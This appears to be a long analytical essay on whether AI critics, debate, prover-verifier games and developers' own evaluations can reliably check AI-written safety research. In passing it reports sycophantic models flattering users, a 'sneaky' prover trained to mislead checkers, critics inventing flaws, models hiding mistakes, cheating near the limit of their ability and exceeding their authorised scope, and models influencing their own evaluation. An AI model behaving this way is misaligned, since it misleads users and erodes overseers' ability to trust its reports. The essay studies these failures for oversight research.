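Scientists work for the approval of editors, funders and colleagues, and medicine has still found drugs that work, so AI-written alignment research might also be useful despite similar pressures. The antidepressant case gives this argument some support, since the published literature correctly reported the direction of the effect for all 12 drugs.

It supports the argument less well where a decision depends on the size of an effect. Suppose a company will release a model only if a new training method removes at least 40% of its deceptive answers. A method that removes 31% should fail, but if reports inflated its effect as much as the antidepressant articles did, it would appear to remove 41% and pass. The FDA avoided this kind of mistake because it could demand the disappointing trials and based its approvals on the full record, which partly explains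 medicine's success.

Approval also affects a model more directly than it affects a scientist. A researcher may wait months for a verdict on one paper, and she can disagree with it and carry on as before. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself in response to many thousands of verdicts. Every copy of the model then has the habits this training produced, whereas scientists differ from one another, and a rival may gain by exposing an exaggeration.

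University staff exaggerated in press releases even though it brought them little or no extra coverage, perhaps because they believed that it would. AI could have an advantage here, because training responds to the rewards that judges actually give. A developer whose judges don't prefer exaggerated reports therefore has less reason to expect training to produce them. The developer would have to measure its judges' preferences, since the judges in several experiments did prefer confident answers.

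Reputation restrains scientists and drug companies to some extent. A false result can damage a career years after publication. Turner and colleagues think lawsuits and public ratings of companies may have contributed to the improvement in antidepressant reporting. If someone discovers a year after training that a model's report was wrong, the model has already learned from the high score. The AI company's reputation may suffer, which gives it a reason to retrain the model, but only if the error becomes known.

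The number of attempts also makes a large difference. The 12 older antidepressants had about six trials each, and the newer trials typically had more than 400 patients. Companies could not run many extra trials in the hope that one would succeed by chance. If a drug did nothing, six independent trials would have a 14% chance of producing at least one significant result in its favour. An agent that ran fifty independent tests of a nonexistent effect would have a 72% chance of getting at least one such result.

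AI research can keep more complete records of its failures than most human laboratories keep. For the eight oldest drugs, Turner and his coauthors relied on paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. To confirm that a trial was unpublished, they searched databases and reference lists, contacted the company, and finally sent it a certified letter. Their results appeared about 20 years after the FDA approved the first of the drugs. If software automatically records every run an agent makes, a developer could compare the agent's report with the list of runs on the day the agent finishes.

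But a log doesn't replace the other parts of the FDA's system. It can show that an agent ran fifty analyses and reported one, but without a plan written before the results came in, it can't show which analysis should have counted. The 12 heart trials with favourable secondary results would pose the same problem, because every result was really in the data. Someone who can reject the work also has to read the log. The FDA's reviews of the four newest drugs in the 2008 comparison were already on its website, but a doctor who read only the journals would still have had an inflated view of those drugs.

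Developers could also apply the idea behind registered reports when they train research agents. A grader would score the agent's plan before any experiment runs, then score only whether the agent followed the plan and described the results fairly. A welcome result would not raise the agent's score. The grader might still give a polished plan a higher score than a good one, and it would need the experiment log to confirm that the agent had done what it claimed.

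## AI critics trained to find flaws

Human experts who grade an agent's plans and reports miss many flaws. A developer can give them a critic, which is a model trained or prompted to find flaws in another model's output. Confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it, so a reviewer who would have missed a bug may recognise it once the critic quotes the line. But she may also believe the critic when it reports a flaw that isn't there.

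In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to imitate critiques written by people, then showed eight of its critiques to people reviewing a summary of a story or article. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% with them. The critiques didn't noticeably lower reviewers' standards, since the writers judged 73% of the reviewers' points valid without them and 71% with them. But the model could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models.

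### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. They first had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To make the bugs harder to find, the researchers also asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries.

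The same contractor then compared four critiques of the program, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems or invented any, and how good it was overall. The reward model learned from the overall rankings.

CriticGPT's reward was therefore still an approval signal, but it came from judges who knew of at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Raters with no known bug to refer to often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because these inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

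A long critique is more likely than a short one to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search that runs when the critic writes. It repeatedly makes the critic quote another piece of the code and comment on it, which yields 28 candidate critiques. It then keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of quoted passages

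where a larger k favours longer critiques. For example, a critique with two quotations might score 2.0 and one with five might score 1.4. At k = 0.1, the search keeps the short one (2.2 against 1.9). At k = 0.3, it keeps the long one (2.9 against 2.6). The researchers could adjust k without retraining the critic, but they did not know which setting would give the best training data.

### What the critic found and what people added

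Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and the models caught many more of those bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years of Python experience who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. The natural bugs were fairly easy to find, because the set contained only bugs that a contractor had already noticed.

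Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those by people working alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

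CriticGPT also seemed to work outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down "flawless" answers this heavily only 6% of the time. However, the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Persuasion could also explain some of the increase, since the raters had read the critiques and there were no known correct answers to check their judgments against.

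In one harder test with known answers, the researchers showed contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code, and an early critic's comments did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get failures that looked convincing, while the critic got one attempt at each solution. Training for approval could create a similar imbalance, because it selects from a huge number of attempts the ones that a judge is least likely to fault.

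### Finding errors in proofs

Reviewers can test a program by running it, but they usually have to check a mathematical proof step by step. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged or a retraction notice had confirmed. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the harder ones, and merges the resulting reports. It also searches the web for signs of invented references or theorems.

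The tool found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind it, found 16 (55.2%) in a single pass. The best system in the original SPOT study scored 21.1%, but its grader was stricter, which explains part of the difference. Some of the retraction notices might also have been in a newer model's training data. Still, some of the tool's work was clearly more than recall. In a paper on Banach spaces, it constructed a counterexample to a false claim that the single pass had accepted.

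Every paper in this test had a known error, so the test didn't measure how often the tool objects to sound proofs. Some evidence comes from a survey of authors who used earlier versions before submitting to two computer science conferences. Among respondents, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other called the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact, and a frequent complaint was that the tool declared a correct argument false. More than 90% still found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Authors know their own proofs and can quickly dismiss a bad objection, but someone who has to approve another system's safety argument may not recognize one.

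### Finding errors in whole papers

Most errors in research papers are not in proofs. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had AI models insert errors into published machine learning papers, each undermining a central claim, and collected 713 cases. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, located the error 19.2% of the time within three guesses and 39.1% within ten. In the harder task described in *ProReviewer* (2026), a system has to write a full review and mention the error without being asked to look for one. The best system mentioned 27% of the errors inserted into 115 papers. It recorded some of the others in its log but left them out of the review.

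Newer models have done much better on newer benchmarks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, and the weakest system, a commercial review tool, found 30. All the systems together found 93.

The seven flaws that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader could not rule out p-hacking, but no system flagged this.

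Combining systems is less attractive when someone has to read all their comments. The systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. He did not measure how many were wrong.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and false alarms. The researchers inserted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors included wrong numbers, faulty equations, misreported citations and contradictions. The researchers also tested their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and reads the cited papers.

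| Reviewer | Astrophysics errors found | Machine learning errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |

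The choice of model and prompt mattered more than the rest of the system. With a shorter version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% on astrophysics, not significantly below Skepthical. Skepthical's clearest advantage was in finding misreported citations in astrophysics. It found 46.7% of them, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers too, but according to its logs it never did. Developers who want a critic to check cited sources should therefore make that check compulsory.

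The researchers measured false alarms on copies of the papers with nothing inserted. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. The exception was flags about mathematics, of which 30% were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

However, these rates depend on other AI systems. On the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, Skepthical raised 106 flags, about seven per paper, and the adjudicators judged only three clearly false. Either ordinary preprints contain many small errors or the adjudicators accepted too many flags. The only human check covered one paper and did not examine false alarms. For mathematics, the adjudicator was Skepthical's own mathematics module, which could favour Skepthical.

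The benchmark also leaves out much of what a reviewer of alignment research has to judge. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded questions about whether controls are missing, whether the experiments are adequate, and whether the evidence supports the interpretation, because these generally have no clear ground truth.

### Feedback on alignment experiment plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model on this kind of judgment. They collected about 360 alignment research proposals from two training programmes for safety researchers. For each proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for one person to carry out in about a week.

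The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model used in place of a human expert. It was instructed to be reasonably suspicious of the plan's claims, write a detailed report on the plan's strengths and weaknesses, and score the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write. The reward was therefore based on Opus's opinion of the plan, not on the results the experiment would have produced.

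Training Haiku directly on Opus's scores raised them by 18 points. Even with this direct training, the researchers had to stop it by hand, because further training made the model's outputs all much the same. The method also needs more expert judgments than human experts could ever supply, so Ye and Benton looked for a cheaper judge that could do most of the scoring.

At first, Haiku judged the plans, using the same instructions as Opus. Within a few hundred training steps, the scores Opus gave stopped rising and began to fall, because training was fitting the plans to Haiku's preferences, which beyond a certain point no longer matched Opus's. At best, training with Haiku as the judge achieved 39% of the 18-point gain, or about seven points.

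A better method was to train the Haiku judge to reproduce Opus's written critiques and scores, and to update it regularly with critiques of the latest plans. This achieved the full gain with a tenth as many judgments from Opus. The written critiques seem to matter, because in a parallel experiment on short stories, a judge trained only on the expert's scores stopped being useful within about 200 steps of each update.

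This is useful for a laboratory whose few excellent experts have little time. But "the full gain" means only that Opus rated the plans as highly as if it had judged them all. If Opus overrates plans that sound thorough, the method will reproduce that mistake, and it will look like success in the measurements. This worry is realistic because Baig and colleagues found that only one of the models they tried was distinguishable from guessing when ranking safety research proposals.

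Running the experiments would be a better test. Researchers could carry out 20 plans that Opus rated highly and 20 that it rated poorly, without knowing which were which, and then compare how much they learned from each group. This would take about 40 weeks of work, and they would still have to judge how much they had learned.

### Why a critic can be convincing and wrong

People who can't reliably judge research may find it easier to judge a critique of it. But a critic trained on their verdicts is rewarded for persuading them, so it can learn to be convincing and wrong, just as the model it criticises can. Adding a second critic to check the first raises the same problem, unless something other than approval eventually determines whether a flaw is real.

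Suppose a critic can find the real flaw in 30% of flawed reports and earns one point for each flaw its judge accepts. The judge accepts 90% of real flaws and 40% of invented ones. If the critic raises only the real flaws it finds, it averages 0.27 points per flawed report. If it also invents a flaw in the other 70%, it averages 0.55, and about half of the flaws the judge accepts are invented.

A penalty for rejected flaws would help at first. At these rates, a critic that invents flaws loses points on average once the penalty exceeds two thirds of a point. But if the critic learns to make its inventions convincing 70% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 2.3 points. With a penalty that large, the critic would also lose points on average by reporting real but subtle flaws that the judge accepts only half the time, so the penalty would suppress the criticisms a developer most needs.

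CriticGPT's invented bugs were often specific and technical, so a busy reader could easily believe them. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into human ratings even as they remove old ones. Critics can also be misled themselves, as reviewers were when they believed an agent's report. There are three main proposals for basing a critic's reward on something more reliable than its judge's opinion.

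### Rewarding only verified flaws

The most direct approach is to train the critic on confirmed errors, as OpenAI did with inserted bugs. The developer can also include sound work and reduce the critic's reward for every flaw it invents there. The best evidence for this approach is that CriticGPT outperformed human reviewers by a wide margin on inserted bugs and by a smaller one on naturally occurring bugs.

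A critic trained on planted errors learns to find the kinds of errors that were planted, and can miss others. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Current models found nearly all of Litvak's first set, and he had to start deleting text to make the test hard. A developer can easily plant a wrong number in a safety report, but to plant a subtle conceptual error, it needs an argument it already knows is sound, and alignment researchers may have few of those.

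### Debate between models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge and each is rewarded for winning. The idea is that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack, because the dishonest model has to protect every step of its argument, while its opponent only has to expose one flawed step.

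Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported perhaps the best-known success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same kind of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and quotations, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model had no opponent to answer it, and the judges made more errors as it became more persuasive.

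As McAleese and colleagues point out, most such experiments used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could therefore help just by quoting the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on other tasks. When the debaters had no extra information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

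A deeper problem arises when an argument is too long for either debater to find its flaw. Barnes described this in *Debate update* (2020) as the problem of obfuscated arguments. For example, a 200-step argument that a model is safe might contain one wrong step, even though every step looks plausible. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error, and the debater presenting the argument may not know where it is either. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 5% chance of including the wrong one. The judge also can't rely on a debater's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any sound argument of that length.

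*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The paper proves that honest debaters can succeed without far more computing power than their opponents, but only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those probabilities. Nobody knows how many arguments about AI safety meet this condition.

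### Training solvers to write for weaker checkers

A developer can also make the work easier for the critic to check. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can judge correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover sometimes played a helpful role, earning reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and sometimes a sneaky role, earning reward for wrong solutions that did. The two models took turns training, so the verifier kept training on new kinds of misleading solutions.

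As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they had played no part in the game. This suggests that writing for a weak AI checker can also make work clearer to people. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. A developer could train critics on that model's errors, which might be harder to find than errors that people insert.

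However, the prover-verifier game requires known correct answers. The verifier learns from them, and they determine whether the prover earns its reward in its helpful or sneaky role. Developers don't have such answers for claims about how a future model will behave. They could train a prover on mathematics and then ask it for alignment arguments, hoping that its clear style carries over. But the style might carry over without the correctness, which would leave readers who had learned to trust that style worse off.

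### What a critic can establish without ground truth

A critic can still settle some questions when nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. It can show that a report contradicts itself, that a cited paper found the opposite, or that a number changes when someone reruns the code. It can also produce a counterexample, as Google's tool did. In each case, a reader can confirm the flaw without trusting the critic, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the critic has become. A developer could require every serious objection to include something a reader can check, such as a line of code or a calculation, and give no credit for objections that don't.

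A critic that finds nothing provides much weaker evidence. Suppose 30% of reports have a serious flaw, and the critic catches 70% of flaws and raises no false alarms. A report that passes still has an 11% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are a kind the critic catches only 20% of the time, the chance is 26%, barely below the original 30%. When the likely flaw is a missing control or a mistaken assumption, a developer can't determine which case applies from detection rates measured on papers with wrong numbers and reversed citations.

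Critics can also identify what an argument takes for granted. If an agent's report concludes that a model will be honest in deployment because it was honest in tests, a critic may point out that the model could have recognised the tests. The critic can then propose an experiment for people to run that hides the signs of testing better. If the model behaves differently, the objection was right. If it behaves the same, either the objection was wrong or the model recognised the new test too, and a critic cannot tell which by reading the report.

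## Developers judging the safety of their own models

When a critic objects to a safety claim, someone at the company has to decide whether the objection justifies delaying the release. The people who decide have often spent months on the model and want it to succeed. OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It released the update, withdrew it within days, and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong.

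### An update that test users liked

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes involving user memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a statement a few days earlier, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said more simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

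Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model through its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how users react to different versions, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI's written guidelines discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests the update had to pass measured it.

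OpenAI therefore had to weigh good measurements against a vague impression, and it launched because the test users reacted well. It completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

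The users' reactions were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings of that kind. A model trained this way should do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse. The standard test questions were more independent of the new signal, but they weren't broad enough to catch sycophancy, so the expert testers were best placed to notice it.

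The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI does not report how often its testers find an update slightly off when nothing is wrong with it. If they say this about half of all updates, stopping every update they flag would block many improvements. But the company could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. It has since said it will treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative impression. Previously, it used tests for these problems mostly to track progress.

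### Five answers that add no information

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda described a more general reason why people discount bad news. In motivated reasoning, people tend to reach the conclusion they want by searching for and weighing evidence selectively. Kunda argued that they also need reasons that seem to justify the conclusion. Someone who has found such reasons can sincerely believe she is being objective. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that this happened with GPT-4o, since the company may simply have trusted numbers more than impressions.

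A sycophantic assistant makes motivated reasoning easier because it can supply plausible reasons on request. Suppose a developer is 70% sure that a model is safe. She asks an AI assistant about five parts of the evidence, and each time it agrees that the evidence points to safety. She treats each answer as doubling the odds, so her odds rise from 7:3 to 224:3, making her 98.7% sure.

Doubling the odds is correct only if the assistant is twice as likely to agree when the model is safe as when it isn't. If the assistant always agrees, its agreement is equally likely in both cases, so it is no evidence of safety and she should still be 70% sure.

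A real assistant probably objects sometimes. If it agrees that a model is safe for 95% of safe models and 85% of unsafe ones, five independent agreements should raise her confidence from 70% to about 80%. Five answers from the same assistant are unlikely to be independent, so even that is too high. An objection would be much more informative, because the assistant objects to unsafe models three times as often as to safe ones (15% against 5%). A single objection should lower her confidence from 70% to 44%.

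Motivated reasoning would do the most damage when the assistant objects, because a hopeful developer is most likely to explain away an objection. She might decide that the assistant misunderstood, reword the question and ask again. If she asks a second time whenever it objects, and the second answer is independent of the first, it will agree that the model is safe for 99.75% of safe models and 97.75% of unsafe ones. Its agreement is then almost no evidence of safety, although she may feel that she has tested her view against criticism.

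Before relying on an AI assistant's safety advice, a developer can measure how often the assistant wrongly agrees that a model is safe. The developer could give it reports on past models whose faults are now known, ask about them in the hopeful way its staff normally would, and count how many the assistant agrees are safe. Without this test, the developer has no basis for deciding how much weight to give the assistant's agreement.

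### What agreement does to users

Experiments on personal advice suggest that agreement makes people more certain. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 AI models endorse users' actions, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post, the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of the posts.

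The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI response that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the human consensus that they were wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI over eight rounds. People who got sycophantic responses rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

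Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and were more willing to use it again. A research team that can choose between assistants might therefore come to prefer the one that agrees with it. The effects remained when the researchers controlled for personality and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem to be limited to unusually trusting people. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person's perspective. For a safety researcher, the equivalent would be an assistant that is less likely to mention how a sceptic would read her results.

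The effect may not be the same size in research. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed users with one that did not, so part of the difference may come from the second AI making people less sure of themselves. Few people can be neutral about their own quarrels, and a safety researcher usually has colleagues who will challenge her. No comparable experiment seems to have tested researchers judging a safety claim.

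There also seems to be no documented case in which an assistant's sycophantic advice swayed a safety decision. Sycophancy influenced the GPT-4o launch through test users' ratings, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone asked the model whether to release it. Greenblatt has heard of an older Anthropic model that made up bad reasons why a safety research agenda was unhelpful, apparently because of bias against the agenda rather than sycophancy. He couldn't easily reproduce this with newer models.

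The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened. Staff conversations with an assistant are private, and someone who grows more confident after one may not realise that the assistant influenced her. AI companies use their models in safety work. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, points out that Anthropic, under time pressure, used the model to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

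### The dispute over Anthropic's system cards

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt complains about two system cards, the one for Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. He attributes part of the gap between the cards and his experience to his unusual use of the models, and part to Anthropic overfitting to its metrics and its staff's experience. He suggests that commercial incentives or other biases may explain the rest, but says it is unclear how misleading Anthropic's communication is.

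Anthropic's safety claims may be accurate and still give readers the wrong expectation. *Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 had a safety profile "as good as, or better than, any other frontier model in the industry". This comparison could be true even if Opus 4.6 and every other leading model produce reports that overstate the quality of their work.

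Greenblatt was also sceptical about the next card, which called Claude Mythos Preview Anthropic's best-aligned model by a significant margin "on essentially every dimension we can measure". He had not used that model and based his doubts on public documents. One of his doubts was about fixed tests. In his experience, models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit moves as they improve.

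For example, suppose models cheat on a quarter of the tasks at the limit of their ability and on none of the easier ones. In a fixed set of 100 tasks, 40 are at the old model's limit, so it cheats on 10. Only 12 are at the new model's limit, so it cheats on 3. The measured rate falls by 70%, but a user who gives the new model harder work will see it cheat as often as the old one did. Greenblatt accepts that Anthropic may instead have been right each time it said its models had improved, with the earliest ones starting from a low baseline.

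In the comments on the Redwood Research post, an employee of an AI lab partly defended the view that current models are well aligned. He accepted Greenblatt's description of these behaviours and later added that he had probably underestimated their importance. But he argued that current models mostly lack more frightening faults that many people had expected by now, such as scheming or coherently pursuing power. Greenblatt largely agreed that current models don't scheme, but he thought this was only modestly good news because he had never considered scheming likely at this level of ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" should mean, which more tests of the same models would not settle.

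The employee also complained that some safety researchers treat each new fault as bad news but don't treat the absence of an expected fault as good news. If he is right, critics of AI companies are prone to motivated reasoning too, since people who have predicted danger for years may want to be proved right.

Another commenter said that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of the behaviours Greenblatt described, at least a month before his post. The commenter had heard this from a company that builds training tasks for Anthropic. If this second-hand account is true, people at Anthropic had recognised the problem and were trying to fix it before Greenblatt published his complaint.

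The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, had made a deeper objection to the earlier system card for Claude 4. He asked whether Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. As with the agreeing assistant, a favourable result is weak evidence of safety if an unsafe model would also have produced it.

Anthropic has since tried to answer that question. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. According to the review, Anthropic claimed that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the company's tests. The first claim is reassuring only if the second is true, and the second will be harder to defend as models become more capable.

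### Asking sixteen employees

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, including research on AI. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was an internal survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

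METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The company also revealed its own expectations by placing the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, based on its earlier experiments with software developers.

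Contacting only the five employees who gave worrying answers can bias the result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 4 of 16 employees believe that a model meets the threshold, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six will then say that the model meets the threshold, three of them by mistake. If the company talks only to those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three believers, missing the fourth, who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer. Talking to all 16 would have produced the correct count of four.

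In its original review, METR also objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. One of the five employees never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could not accurately claim that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR dropped this objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, called the process "marking their own homework" and warned of groupthink and social pressure, though he did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. METR, which had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

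METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was too weak to establish it. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field. Anthropic couldn't have had the second kind of evidence when it released the model on 5 February. For the next survey, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer closer to "very low", such as a chance below 1%.

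### Claude rates Claude's work

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. It disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

Having Claude rate its own role could bias the index in either direction. Claude might give itself too much credit, which would make automation look more advanced than it is. That would make the product look better, but it would also strengthen the safety warning. Underrating Claude's role would be more dangerous, because the company might respond too late. If Anthropic rated later months with a newer model, some of the rise in the index could also come from the change of rater. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random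 sample of the work from both months without knowing which month each item came from.

Much of the evidence on Opus 4.6 is similar self-assessment. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the LessWrong version of the post that quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh, also complains that most of the model's system card is "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision.

Outsiders may also depend on the developer's models and data. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good as before, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. This is an independent interpretation of Anthropic's own measurement. Others at METR disagree with him, and he disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second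 person had.

### Bad news, delays and outside evaluators

Developers publish a good deal of bad news about their own work, so they do not always favour the reassuring conclusion. OpenAI called its own GPT-4o launch "the wrong call". Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal their mistakes. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that model's system card, Anthropic also admitted that a new 24-hour round of alignment tests had missed the most concerning behaviours, which it discovered only by monitoring staff who were already using the model.

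Delaying a release is stronger evidence that a developer takes bad news seriously, because it costs money. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Such cases show that unfavourable findings can change a decision, but outsiders rarely learn when a company has explained a finding away, so they can't tell how often that happens.

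Outside evaluators are less invested in a model's success, but they need time and access. According to the critical post about the Opus 4.6 card, outside testers got only days with the model. METR saw non-public evidence for its review of the Risk Report, but it officially began that work a month after the model's release and published it two months later. This was too late to affect the launch, though the review could improve the next report.

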